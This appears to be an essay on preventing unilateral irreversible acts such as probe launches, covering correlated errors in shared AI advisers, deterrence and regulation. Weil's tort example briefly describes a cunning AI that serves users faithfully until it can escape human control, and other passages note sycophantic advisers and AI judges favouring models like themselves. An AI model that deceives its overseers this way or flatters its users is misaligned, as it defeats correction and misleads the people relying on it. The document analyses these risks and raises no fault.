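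Bybit's staff reviewed and signed transfers through a web interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the attack to one of that company's developers, whom the attackers tricked earlier in the month. They took over his workstation, stole temporary credentials for the company's cloud account, and worked during his normal hours to avoid notice. They then altered the interface. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

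The signers could have caught the deception if their devices had clearly shown what each person was about to sign. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) names signing without that information, or "blind signing", as one of two critical weaknesses, along with the malware. Bybit's three signers did not meet the standard of the nuclear two-person rule, because none of them was in a position to notice that something was wrong.

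A threshold protects against deception only if an attacker has to deceive the keyholders separately. If an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling each of three keyholders, and each checks the request in a different way, the chance of fooling all three is one in 8,000. If all three rely on the same screen, falsifying that screen fools them all, so the chance stays at 5%, and adding more keyholders who use the same screen does not reduce it.

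Keyholders for an irreversible step should therefore receive the request through separate channels, on equipment from different suppliers, and in a form they can read. Before signing, each could write in their own words what they are authorizing and compare it with what the others wrote. This would be tedious for an exchange that moves money every day, but manageable for a group that might authorize one probe launch in a century.

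### Removing the capability

The Department of Energy's order ranks protections against a nuclear accident. Staff should first eliminate the hazard if they can. If not, they should use engineered protections, preferably ones that work without anyone activating them, and rely on procedures only where engineering can't do the job. The same ranking makes sense against lone defection. Removing a launcher would come first, locking it second, and relying on a norm against using it last.

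South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and took them apart around 1990, and international inspectors later checked its account. A future government that wanted to use a nuclear bomb would first have to rebuild the programme, which would take time and might attract attention. But the removal was only partial, because South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium and its scientists kept what they knew.

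Removal also depends on finding everything. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators working for the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible. The official inventory was wrong, as it was for the smallpox vials, though the vials were overlooked by accident and Syria almost certainly kept its sarin deliberately.

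There can be good reasons to keep a dangerous capability. Scientists have used the remaining smallpox virus to test drugs and vaccines, and WHO member states have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy it. More generally, the economist Thomas Schelling objected in the early 1960s that disarmament alone would not make anyone safe, because the advantage would go to whoever could rearm fastest. The same could happen if every government dismantled its probe launchers, because the first to rebuild one in secret would have no competitors. Inspectors would still have to watch for construction, though that is easier to detect than a decision to use an existing launcher.

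The simplest option is never to build the capability. No government can yet spare the energy for a fast probe, so for now the restraint would mostly forbid what nobody can do. Restraint would get much harder if somebody built Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors. The group would have to forbid anyone to build a swarm until the reflection was over, or control the launchers once a swarm existed.

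### Removing knowledge

Knowledge is harder to remove than hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The company did not want the model to extend what freely available AI could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

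The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because hacking draws on general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot was trying to increase. A model that is good at finding mistakes in software can use that skill to repair the software or to attack it. Moonshot might not have been able to remove more of the hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

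Moonshot's restraint also did little to limit what an attacker could get. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the same tasks. An attacker who wanted a model that was better at hacking could download that one. Once Moonshot published Kimi's weights, which it planned to do by 4 November, the attacker could also train Kimi further on the material the company had left out. Withholding knowledge is a collective restraint, and one developer that declines to join can undo much of it.

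The attempt was still worthwhile if its downsides were small and it gave defenders some time. But that time is short, since the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What custody can hold

Custody works best for things that are scarce, countable and hard to make. A laboratory that sends its last smallpox sample to Atlanta no longer has any smallpox, and inspectors can count vials or weigh plutonium. Custody works less well for knowledge, because a scientist who hands over a design still remembers it, and so does everyone he has told. Inspectors can't establish how many people understand an idea.

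Even perfect secrecy can't stop others from working out the secret for themselves, as amateurs did with the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem that another group has already solved, and each has a 10% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that the first group is still the only one with the solution is 35% after one year and about 0.5% after five. Better security would not change either figure, because the ten groups don't need to steal the solution.

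In 1980, whoever controlled the smallpox samples controlled the danger. Scientists have since published the virus's genetic sequence, and David Evans's horsepox synthesis suggests that a laboratory could rebuild smallpox from ordered DNA. Destroying the samples in Atlanta and Siberia would prevent a theft from either place, but it would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. The useful safeguard now is for companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences before shipping them.

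Most dangerous capabilities need several ingredients, and it makes sense to guard whichever is hardest to get. The basic physics of an atomic bomb has been public for decades, so inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium. For probes, the hardest ingredients to get are probably the launcher and its energy supply. A joint lock on the launchers could work while they stayed scarce. If launchers became as easy to build as DNA is to order, somebody else would build one even if the keyholders guarded their own perfectly.

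## Checking whether shared AI advisers reduce or repeat errors

Five keyholders can read a request on separate machines and still ask the same AI whether to approve it, and five governments deciding separately whether to cool the planet could do the same. If they all consult one AI, or several AIs trained on much the same text, their errors will no longer be independent.

### Shared and private errors

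To model this, split each actor's error into a part that all the actors share and a private part. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the shared part's fraction of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The error of actor i is then

√ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × E_i

S is the same for everyone, and E_i is different for each actor. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so the total error is as large as before whatever ρ is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses the same formula to simulate panels of AI advisers with correlated errors.

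For any given value of S, the remaining errors are independent, so the earlier formula still works. Each actor goes wrong with probability

p(S) = F((V* + √ρ × S) / √(1 − ρ))

and the chance that at least one of N actors takes the step is the average of 1 − (1 − p(S))^N over all values of S.

Take the five-actor case with V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5. If the shared error happens to be zero, each actor has a 7.9% chance of mistaking the step for a good one, and the chance that at least one takes it is 34%. If S is 2, so that the adviser is badly over-optimistic, each actor's chance is 72%, and a majority vote would approve the step 86% of the time. Averaging over all values of S gives these results:

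| Shared fraction of the variance (ρ) | Someone acts alone | A majority of five errs | All five err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A shared adviser makes members' estimates more similar, so lone outliers become rarer but joint mistakes become more common. With independent errors, a majority vote cuts the danger nineteenfold. The reduction is about fourfold at ρ = 0.5, and there is none at ρ = 1, because all five voters make the same error. A group whose members share an adviser should still vote, since a majority can't be wrong unless at least one member is, but it should treat a unanimous vote as much weaker evidence than it looks.

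Shared advice also protects a large group less than a small one. Among a thousand actors who share 90% of their error variance, the chance that someone takes the harmful step is still about one half. Their private errors are small, but with so many actors, at least one is likely to be large enough to matter.

### What a better adviser changes

The table keeps the size of the errors fixed, but good advice should make them smaller. Suppose each of the five actors forms an independent estimate and averages it with one from a shared AI that is as accurate as they are. Or suppose the AI's errors are half as large as theirs, and they sensibly give its estimate four times the weight of their own.

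| Advice | One actor errs | Someone acts alone | A majority of five errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| From an AI as accurate as the actors | 7.9% | 24% | 3.9% |
| From an AI with errors half as large | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The adviser that is only as accurate as the group's members halves each actor's chance of error and more than halves the chance of lone action, but it makes the majority slightly less reliable. Even a mediocre shared adviser therefore helps a group that has no vote, while a group that already has a binding vote benefits only if the adviser is clearly better than its members.

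Economists and computer scientists know a version of this result as algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that rank the same job applicants. It shows that the firms' decisions can be worse overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgment. When the shared ranking misplaces a good applicant, no other firm has an independent ranking that might catch the mistake. Each firm still has a reason to adopt the algorithm, because doing so improves its own hiring.

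The size of the loss depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But a hiring market involves many decisions, and a firm that overlooks one good applicant can hire another, while a group deciding whether to launch a probe has no such fallback.

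People may give good advice too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would. Actors who discount an accurate adviser this heavily keep most of their private errors, and so most of the risk that one of them will be an outlier.

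An adviser may also share its users' existing errors. For example, an AI trained on the writings of Victoria's acclimatisers would probably have recommended introducing rabbits.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence on the value of ρ for real advisers comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

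Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A user who picks advisers from different companies could still end up with near-duplicates.

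Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models had more overlap in their mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap expected by chance given their accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

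Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, all the models that give the correct answer are marked as making the same error. That would inflate the overlap in errors most among the best models. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole result, since Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings.

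Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, a panel of k models is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 votes. However many similar models the panel added, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. If the underlying errors follow a bell curve, a φ of 0.39 at these error rates corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 in the five-actor model.

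The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine members were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, but independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are differences of opinion. But the panel was also worth about two votes on an unrelated task.

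More recent models show the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told from the votes which model was right.

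Forecasting is closer to what a would-be defector has to do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events on the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by Kohli's formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

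That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured every forecast against an outcome of 0 or 1, so an unlikely outcome pushes all the forecasters' errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but only about as far as it would have by learning more about the answer. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were. A government with no forecasting record of its own might rely on the models more.

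### From test questions to unprecedented steps

Unlike a multiple-choice question, the decision whether to launch a probe doesn't come with a short list of answers, one of which is known to be correct. The adviser's most important contribution may be a consideration the user hadn't thought of, and several advisers could reason well but all overlook the same one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions with no single right answer to 25 models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver.

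Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study compared the models' answers with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as convergence. The models' answers passed that level two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some real sameness remains. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, and people might also favour rivers. In the 2026 paper's own sample, 80.5% of 750 answers used the river, but changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

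It is hard to say whether ρ would be higher or lower for real decisions about irreversible steps than for test questions. It could be higher because very little has been written about matters such as the long reflection, so models may all draw on the same few essays. It could be lower because actors would describe the step in different words and with different hopes, which could draw different advice from the same model. Part of the question also concerns values, where the idea of a shared error may not apply at all, and Sasahara and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions that have a true answer. The test results are good evidence that getting advice from several companies doesn't guarantee independence, but poor evidence for any particular value of ρ.

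### Advisers that flatter their users

Developers train AI models partly on what people like, and people like to hear that they are right. An adviser that agrees with each actor would have a different effect from one that gives everybody the same opinion, because it could enlarge private errors by giving each actor arguments for their first impression. If those errors grew by 50%, the chance that someone takes the harmful step would rise from 57.8% to 77%.

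Flattery that multiplies every estimate by 1.5 would not change which actors favour the step, but it could still do damage. Suppose a group of five has agreed to act only on estimates above 1.13, which keeps the danger at 8%. With the inflated estimates, more actors would exceed that threshold by mistake, and the danger would rise to 18%.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether flattery makes people's decisions diverge. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or which policy to support. They stated their initial leaning, then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary AI or talked to one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI flattered participants, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it.

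Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had the AI than if they didn't. Those with the AI also chose more accurately when a decision had a correct answer. More than 80% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the AI would push people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than having no AI.

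Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI's information outweighed its flattery. That makes a shared adviser more likely to restrain an outlier than to encourage one, at least in ordinary decisions after a short conversation. The finding doesn't cover a person who has wanted to settle the stars for twenty years and discusses it with an agreeable AI every evening. An average effect could also hide a few people whom the AI made more extreme, and outliers matter more here than the average participant.

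### Checks before relying on an adviser

Users often compare advisers by how often they agree, but good advisers agree because they are both right. Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of yes-or-no questions. Goel and colleagues' measure allows for this. In its simplest form it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

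If those two advisers agreed on 94% of the questions, the result would be (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, so most of their mistakes would coincide. To calculate expected agreement, the user needs questions with known answers, preferably as similar as possible to the decision at hand.

A user who knows roughly how accurate the advisers are can also check whether they disagree often enough. According to Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time should split, with at least two on each side, on 95% of questions. In their simulation with ρ = 0.5, the panel split this way on only 63% of questions. It was also unanimously wrong on about one in 66 questions, compared with one in 20 million for independent advisers. Too little disagreement is therefore a warning that the advisers may share errors, though easy questions can also produce it.

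Members who write down their estimates before they talk should also write them down before they see any AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining people with AI, using over 41,000 existing human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, the person and the AI judged separately, and another person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases.

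But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time, because people and AI often find the same cases hard. For an irreversible step, it would be safer to treat disagreement as a reason not to act. If five actors each form their own estimate first, and can act only if one equally accurate AI independently approves, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 57.8% to 9%. An equally good step still goes ahead 84% of the time. This shared veto fails if an actor can keep asking other AIs until one approves, as an author can keep submitting a paper to journals.

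It is less clear whether members should then talk to one another. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) summarizes the mixed evidence on human groups. In one experiment, seeing other people's estimates made a crowd's estimates less diverse but no more accurate. In others, influence improved the estimates when no central figure dominated the network, and small groups that deliberated separately were more accurate than the average of a large crowd. Members could therefore talk in small separate groups before they combine their estimates.

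Sharing information may do more than sharing training to make people wrong together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a forecasting tournament with 6,608 participants. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Those on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters from different teams. The organizers may not have assigned teams at random, so other similarities among teammates could explain part of this.

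AI advisers should differ in origin by more than the company that made them. Kohli's seven model families were equivalent to barely two independent votes. Using one AI to check another doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

People are the most obvious choice for advisers whose errors differ from an AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which people often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed. Groups with several people and several AIs were the most reliable. A group considering a probe launch might therefore gain more from one well-informed sceptic who has not used AI than from a tenth AI model.

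Finally, an actor should tell the adviser that others can also take the step, and ask how many there are. An AI asked only "should I do this?" may assess the step as if only the user could take it. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the adviser tells each of the five actors that four others are deciding. If each then acts only on an estimate above 1.13, the chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 41% to 6%. The adviser could also list the actors who have already declined, since people learn better from what others have done than from a hypothetical case. But if those four declined after consulting the same AI, their refusals may largely reflect its opinion rather than four independent judgments, so it helps to ask what they thought before they consulted it.

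## Choosing between punishing defection and preventing it

An actor can hear good advice, lose the vote and still want to go ahead. If it also has the means, the others can either stop it beforehand (ex ante) or threaten to punish it afterwards (ex post). Most law relies on threats because they are cheaper than prevention. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) gives the example of putting a police officer in every car, which would prevent bad driving but would be absurdly expensive.

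### When a penalty deters

Suppose an actor expects to gain G from a forbidden step and faces a penalty S with probability d. If it cares only about its own gains and losses, the threat deters it only if

d × S > G

For example, if a company expects to make $10 million from the step and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $40 million to deter it. If the company is worth only $20 million, the most it can expect to lose is $5 million on average, so no fine can deter it. Better detection could, since a 60% chance of being caught would raise that expected loss to $12 million. A promised payment for holding off adds to the penalty, because a defector would forfeit it.

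Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, shows that people weigh the harm correctly when the fine equals the harm divided by d, the chance of having to pay. A factory that does $100 of damage and has a 50% chance of paying for it should pay $200. Under that rule, the factory can still pollute whenever its gain is larger than the damage. A group that wants nobody to take a step needs a penalty that outweighs the gain from taking it. That gain may be much smaller than the harm, so the penalty need not match the harm.

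All this assumes that actors judge their prospects accurately. Some opportunists will overestimate the prize or their chance of escaping punishment, and the most confident one can act for the whole group. If the penalty leaves each of five opportunists facing a net loss as large as its typical error in estimating that loss, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 57.8%, as in the five-actor case. A penalty that would deter a typical actor may therefore be much too small to deter all of them.

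### Why threats fail for irreversible steps

People and firms can often do more harm than they could pay for. Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents*. A defector with $1 billion stands to lose the same $1 billion whether it does $2 billion of damage or ruins humanity's future. Prison adds to the penalty, but an old or dying person can't serve a long sentence. The gain from defecting may have no such limit, since an opportunist who hopes to own a star system expects to gain more than any court could take away.

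The defector may also escape. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) examines attempts in deep space by authorities to pursue criminals and by powerful groups to constrain weaker ones. It concludes that competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand en masse to claim as many resources as possible.

Even a short head start would be hard to make up. Suppose a ship leaves at 90% of the speed of light and the police follow at 99%. Ignoring acceleration time, the chase takes ten months for every month of head start. To catch the ship before it reaches the nearest star, the police have to leave within about five months. If the ship travels at 99% of the speed of light and the police at 99.9%, they have to leave within two weeks. The police would also need their own launcher and fast craft, so the group would have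 to keep a working version of the capability it had agreed not to use. If the ship is too fast for anyone to catch, d is zero for everyone on board, and no penalty is large enough to deter them.

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. A united humanity could therefore probably beat a small defector to its destinations, but only by launching its own probes, which would end the restraint.

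Distance also weakens the motive to punish. Forethought imagines an aggressor who conquers an inhabited galaxy. People in nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and they would probably rather strengthen their own defences than fight a distant war.

If a defection destroys civilization, no court will be left to impose a penalty. A law that would bankrupt a company afterwards therefore gives it no extra reason to be careful with an experiment it thinks has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company's owners may fear for their own lives, but the law doesn't make them consider the risk to the other eight billion people.

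Threats also have little effect on an altruist who is sure of being right, because the altruist weighs the penalty against the benefit to the whole world. Suppose one unit of value in the five-actor case is a trillion dollars, and anyone who acts is certain to pay a $10 billion fine. An altruist who subtracts the fine from the benefit needs an estimate only 0.01 units higher before acting. The chance that someone takes the harmful step falls from 57.8% to 57.2%. Reducing it to 8% would take a fine of about $1.1 trillion. The altruists could get the same result without a fine by acting only on estimates above 1.13 units.

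### Liability or regulation

Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, while safety regulation sets requirements in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability suits ordinary accidents, such as a load falling from a crane. The victim can usually find out whom to sue, and the crane's owner usually has assets or insurance. Under liability, courts also deal only with acts that do harm. Shavell thinks they might face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every dangerous act. Regulation suits nuclear power stations better than liability does, because an owner could not pay for a major accident and a victim might be unable to trace a cancer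 to a leak.

A defector who launches a probe could not pay for the harm and might escape liability, and both are reasons to prefer regulation. Cost also favours regulation, as long as launchers are few and easy to watch. The people planning a launch would understand it better than officials do, which seems to favour liability. But the unilateralist's curse weakens this advantage, because the actor who goes ahead is the one most likely to have overestimated the value of launching.

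Suppose a regulator makes errors twice as large as those of the actors in the five-actor case. The harmful step goes ahead 58% of the time if the actors are free to follow their own estimates, 31% if the regulator alone decides, and 18% if the step needs both a willing actor and the regulator's permission. A poorly informed regulator can therefore be safer than five better-informed actors. However, it also refuses 31% of steps that are as beneficial as this one is harmful.

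### Using both

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers firms that know how much harm they could do and a regulator who knows only the average. Suppose a firm could do $10 million of harm, has $2 million in assets and would be sued for half its accidents. It expects to pay $1 million per accident, so it takes only as much care as a $1 million harm would justify. A regulator could require more care, but would have to set one standard for all firms, which would be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

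If the law uses both regulation and liability, regulation sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower minimum, which saves the safest firms unnecessary expense. But if firms have few enough assets, or a good enough chance of avoiding a lawsuit, none of them does more than the rules require. Liability then adds nothing, and Shavell finds that regulation alone is best.

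Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also argue that the two methods complement each other. They study negligence liability, under which injurers pay only if a court finds that they took too little care. When injurers are uncertain, for instance about how much care a court will demand, liability alone leads them to take the wrong amount of care, and a safety standard can correct this. They too would set the standard lower than if it were the only tool. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, reach a similar result for accidents that kill or badly injure people, where money can't fully compensate the victims.

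These models describe accidents that a society survives, usually many times. An irreversible step is more likely to fall under Shavell's exception, because the defector has too little to lose for punishment to deter them or is beyond its reach. Society then has to rely almost entirely on regulation to prevent the step.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way for courts to deter catastrophes that they could never punish afterwards. Tort law lets people sue those who harm them. Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so current law gives developers too little reason to prevent them. He would have courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that might have been a catastrophe.

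In Noema, Weil describes an AI that reveals its wrong goals early enough for its developer to reprogram it or shut it down. A more cunning system might have served its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm the first system did, even though its developer had also risked the worse outcome.

As a simplified example, suppose releasing a system carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a one in a million chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but no court could collect damages afterward. If courts instead add $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying that penalty, which is also an expected cost of $10 million. This gives the developer a financial reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe,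 and the penalty comes after the smaller accident, when the developer still exists to pay it.

A developer might respond to punitive damages by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the damages depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. This is sensible, but a court would find that effect hard to measure. The court would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If one expert puts it at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, their estimates would lead to punitive damages that differ by a factor of a thousand.

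Weil also concedes that his scheme would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. In the example, if the chance of the smaller accident were 0.01% instead of 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Compulsory insurance would help. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay a billion-dollar award would want to examine the system first and could refuse to cover it, which would prevent the release much as a regulator's refusal would.

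Liability would still not cover some risks. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that one laboratory's progress may cause its rivals to hurry and take less care, and that making the first laboratory pay for the consequences would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

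Weil's proposal is more promising for AI than for probes. AI systems make many small mistakes that courts can examine, whereas a probe launch may not injure anyone until it is too late to sue.

### Ways of preventing the act

Prevention works whether or not the defector fears punishment. A threat deters only people who know about it and take it into account, but a fence around a reservoir, one of Shavell's examples, also stops polluters who never think about fines.

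A licence requires an actor to get permission first, which is often sufficient for a law-abiding altruist. Inspection is meant to find those who didn't ask for permission. Access limits keep essential materials or equipment from anyone without permission, and a launcher that needs several keyholders is a strict example. Interdiction uses force to stop an attempt already under way, for example by cutting off a launcher's power.

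Inspection and interdiction are more likely to succeed when preparations take longer. Suppose inspectors visit each site once a year without warning and have a 50% chance of recognizing a secret launcher. If a launcher takes three years to build, they have a 12.5% chance of missing it. If it takes three months, they have an 87.5% chance of missing it, because there is only a 25% chance that a visit falls within those months.

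Forethought thinks that once people settle other stars, they would have to take the means of preventing defection with them. It suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with enough power to overrule the colony. The nightwatchman would stop the colonists from seizing other people's star systems, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves. Forethought accepts that the first launches might have to wait until people had decided on the rules.

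### What prevention costs

Prevention blocks some good actions, and it blocks more of them when an actor needs several permits. If any one of five regulators can refuse, a single mistaken refusal is enough to stop a good action, just as it is when a vote must be unanimous. A second permit may be worth requiring, but a fifth mostly adds another chance of a mistaken veto.

A party that can stop every launch may also be the only one still able to launch, so the group would depend on that party's restraint. Forethought expects that a nightwatchman, an AI that enforces a few agreed prohibitions, would need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site in a star system. Forethought warns that a government could use such tools to find political dissidents, and would not trust any present government with them. It would probably oppose its own proposal unless people could be sure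 that the AI would enforce only the agreed prohibitions.

A badly chosen rule might also last forever, and a flaw in the nightwatchman that enforces it could be disastrous. If every star system used the same nightwatchman design, and that design had a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, there would be a 1% chance that they all failed together. With a hundred independent designs, each with the same chance of a flaw, universal failure would be almost impossible, but the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 63%. Variety would therefore make things worse if a single rogue nightwatchman could harm everyone.

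Very large harms can also seem to justify almost any precaution. In the simplest model in Shavell's chapters on law enforcement, society should imprison a person if their expected harm in a year exceeds the yearly cost of prison, which was about $24,000 in the United States around 2000. Suppose a probe launch would do a quadrillion dollars of harm. Someone with a one in a billion chance of launching one in a given year would have an expected harm of $1 million, so under this rule they should be imprisoned. Shavell suggests that punishing only people who have committed a harmful act makes it harder for a state to abuse its power. When waiting for the first harmful act would be too late, it is safer to control the launchers than to imprison people who might use one.

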